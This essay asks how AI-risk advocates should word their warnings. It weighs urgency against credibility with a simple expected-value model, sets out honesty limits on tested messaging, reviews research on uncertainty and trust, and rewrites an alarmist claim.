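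On 26 January 2026 Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of AI. He asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing in about 2027. He thought a competent security adviser might call it the most serious national security threat in a century. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

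Amodei nevertheless urged people to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant treating doom as inevitable or thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. In his account, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, sounding like preachers or science-fiction writers and demanding extreme measures without enough evidence. He argued that this made a backlash inevitable, and that as a result politicians in 2026 were thinking mainly about AI's opportunities even though the danger was much closer. He wanted advocates to admit that they might be wrong and to begin with limited rules while looking for evidence that would justify stronger ones.

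Amodei's tone partly reflects what he believes. He regards the risk of misaligned AI as real, but he thinks people who argue that AI will inevitably seek power mistake a vague theory for proof. Soares is much more certain of disaster, so he couldn't honestly adopt the same tone.

Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls "doomerism" a slur and blames the backlash instead on a coordinated effort by business interests and on people who treated the lack of deaths so far as proof that the danger was exaggerated. He agrees that the pause letter was a mistake and that some proposed laws would have covered AI models that were too small. But he thinks most worried people have been remarkably restrained, and that "at some point, restraint means no one hears what you are saying". He complains that Amodei writes "autonomy risks" instead of "AI takeover".

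Neither of them separates the effect of advocates' language from the effects of lobbying and rivalry with China. Events in 2026 offer some support for Mowshowitz's point about being heard. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Fortune, 2026). Coxon's much blunter thread attracted far more attention two months later, though his resignation was also a better news story than a letter.

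Mowshowitz also points out a risk in Amodei's own warnings. Amodei wrote that AI with the abilities he described could be one or two years away, or much further off. Mowshowitz gave such AI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and feared that people would remember a failed prediction. His estimate may prove too low, given how far the *AI 2027* forecasters had shortened their timelines by November. But he is right that a speaker who avoids dramatic language can still lose credibility by giving a date that proves wrong.

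In January Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By September he was proposing limits on the rate of progress, though not a halt. He had said that stronger measures would require stronger evidence of imminent danger, and he could argue that the Hugging Face break-in provided it. Yudkowsky and Soares would still object that such evidence might come too late.

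### Urgency against credibility: an illustration

Suppose an advocate is choosing between a strong warning and a measured one, both compatible with what she believes. The strong warning makes immediate action more likely, but people will be less willing to listen to later warnings if nothing happens soon. It is the better choice if

a × B > q × c × L

Here, a is the increase in the chance of action now, and B is the benefit of that action. The variable c is the decrease in the chance that people heed a later warning, L is the benefit if they heed it, and q is the probability that there will be time for later warnings to matter.

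The example below uses invented numbers. In the example, strong wording makes action now 3 percentage points more likely, but makes people 10 percentage points less likely to heed a later warning. The example also values action at 100 units whenever it comes.

| | Near danger | Distant danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that there is time for later warnings (q) | 20% | 90% |
| Expected gain from strong wording (a × B) | 0.03 × 100 = 3 | 0.03 × 100 = 3 |
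| Expected loss from strong wording (q × c × L) | 0.2 × 0.10 × 100 = 2 | 0.9 × 0.10 × 100 = 9 |
| Better choice | Strong | Measured |

The two choices are equally good when q is 30 percent, so two advocates who agree about the danger, the remedy and the audience will still disagree about tone if their estimates of q fall on opposite sides of that figure. The one with the lower estimate will think the other is wasting humanity's last chance, while the other will think that strong warnings now are destroying trust that everyone will need later. More research on audiences may not settle their argument, because they disagree about when AI will become dangerous.

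An advocate who is unsure whether the danger is near or distant should average over the two cases. If she thinks they are equally likely, q is 55 percent and the expected loss is 5.5, so the measured warning is better. With these numbers, the possibility that the danger is near isn't enough to justify strong wording.

Timelines don't explain every disagreement. Amodei thinks dangerous AI could arrive soon but still prefers measured language. In the model's terms, he seems to believe that strong wording adds little to the chance of action, or even reduces it by causing a backlash. If strong wording added only 1 percentage point, the gain would be 1, and the measured warning would be better even in the near case. Soares's stories about dinners and endorsements are evidence that strong wording adds more than that. Amodei also thinks that strict rules written too early may be bad, which would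 reduce the benefit of acting now.

The model leaves out the trust that other advocates may lose when a warning fails, so an advocate who considers only her own reputation will underestimate the harm of strong wording. People who are sure that time is short also have the most reason to speak loudly, so the public may hear mainly from them even if most worried experts think there is more time. But an incident that confirms a strong warning could raise the speaker's credibility, which would make c negative.

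### What honesty rules out

A lie could pass the model's test if it were frightening enough, so advocates must rule out dishonest messages before applying the test.

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, written in March, the AI entrepreneur and educator Andrew Ng (2026) accuses some campaigners of ignoring that limit. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he strongly disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI, and cites a large British study in which warnings of extinction did poorly and messages about warfare and the environment did better. Ng invests in AI companies and supports a federal law that would override state limits on AI development, but his objection deserves an answer whatever his motives.

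Ng was probably referring to a trial by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as a randomised trial that measured 3,467 British adults' willingness to act on different AI harms. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab says it wants to turn passive concern into active participation and give AI safety campaigners evidence they can use immediately.

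Testing messages isn't dishonest in itself. A doctor who fears that smoking will kill a patient may talk instead about the patient's breathlessness on the stairs, because that is what bothers him. She believes both points, and he would probably not feel deceived if he learned why she chose that one. A campaigner deceives people when she uses a claim she doesn't believe, or hides a purpose that would have changed their response had they known it.

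Some people who worry about AI refuse to argue that data centres use too much water, even though many members of the public dislike data centres for this reason. In *AI #161 Part 2*, one of his weekly reviews, Mowshowitz says the arithmetic makes it overwhelmingly clear that water is not a major issue, and Amodei calls the concern misguided. Both want people to worry more about AI, so they are giving up an argument that would help them. An advocate who accepted the arithmetic but ran advertisements about water anyway would deserve Ng's criticism, however well the advertisements tested.

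Jobs are a harder case. Trippenbach and colleagues think job losses are a real problem, and they openly hope to use concern about everyday harms to win rules that also cover catastrophic risks. They wrote months before Ng, but their openness partly answers him. The philosopher Sissela Bok argued in *Lying* (1978) that people tempted to deceive should ask whether they could defend their reasons in public. Publishing the strategy helps them pass that test, though few people who see an advertisement about jobs will read the paper behind it.

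Suppose a father signs a petition for safety tests on chatbots because he is worried about his daughter. If the campaign uses his signature to demand those tests, it does what he asked, even if the organisers care more about extinction. If they tell legislators that he supports a halt to AI development, they mislead both him and the legislators. They could avoid most of the problem by adding a line to the petition that says they also work to prevent human extinction from AI. Some people would then decline to sign, but the petition would have misled them without that line.

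Hedging can mislead as well. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners expect speakers to give as much information as the conversation requires. If a government adviser thinks AI will probably kill everyone but tells a minister only about deepfakes, the minister will reasonably but wrongly conclude that deepfakes are the adviser's main worry, even if everything the adviser said was true. Asking people to care "even if the risk is tiny" misleads in the same way when the speaker privately puts the risk at 40 percent.

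Advocates don't have to list all their fears every time they speak. A union official at a meeting about pay can leave out extinction without deceiving anyone. But if someone asks her what worries her most about AI, she should answer truthfully, even if another answer tested better with audiences.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Research suggests that advocates usually lose little trust by admitting doubt, at least when they express it as a number. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. They presented facts such as unemployment figures with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range reduced trust only slightly, if at all, while a vague remark that the true figure could be higher or lower reduced it more.

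Admitting limits can even help. Jakob Jensen (2008) found that readers of news stories about cancer research trusted scientists more when the stories reported the work's limitations, especially when the scientists had pointed them out themselves.

But advocates can't always describe their uncertainty in a way that helps. In a 2019 experiment on sea-level rise, Lauren Howe and colleagues found that Americans trusted scientists more when a prediction came with a best and a worst case. The benefit largely disappeared when the scientists added that storm surges made the full extent of the damage unpredictable. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) reviewed experiments on communicating uncertainty and found that reporting disagreement among experts often had harmful effects, while giving numerical ranges usually did not. Uncertainty about AI is mostly the more damaging kind, since experts disagree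 and haven't agreed on a best and worst case.

A confident speaker may also do better until a mistake comes to light. In a study by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007), people judging witnesses in an imaginary trial found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one, but they found the hesitant one more credible after learning that both had made an error. If audiences treat advocates in the same way, certainty helps advocates early and hurts them later, which is the trade-off in the model. However, none of these researchers tested warnings of extinction, and people may react differently to doubt about extinction than to doubt about unemployment figures.

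### Rewriting an alarmist sentence

Suppose an advocate writes, "AI will kill us all by 2030." She actually thinks the chance of this happening within ten years is about 10 percent, and only if companies carry on as they are. She could write:

> If companies keep building more powerful AI before anyone knows how to control it, I think there is about a one-in-ten chance that it will kill everyone within ten years. Congress should decide whether to require companies to pass an independent inspection before they train the next systems.

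The new version is still frightening. "I think" shows that the number is her judgement, and the number lets listeners compare the danger with other risks. The condition shows that the outcome depends on what people do. The original sentence left listeners little to do but believe her or not, whereas the proposed decision gives them something to argue about. One listener may think the chance is nearer 1 percent, while another may accept her figure but find inspections too weak or too expensive.

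An advocate could cite other people's estimates if she describes them accurately. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Those outcomes need not include extinction, so replacing "catastrophic outcomes" with "extinction" would turn a careful estimate into an alarmist claim.

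Soares could use the same structure without softening his view. He would replace "about a one-in-ten chance" with "almost certainly", give "if somebody builds superintelligence" as the condition, and propose a ban.

One objection is that the new version is too long and journalists will cut it. They may keep the number, as Tom's Hardware did when it put Hubinger's estimate in a headline, but could easily drop the condition. An advocate with ten seconds on television might therefore say it in two short sentences: "If they build it before they can control it, I think there's a one-in-ten chance it kills us all. Congress should make them prove they can control it first."
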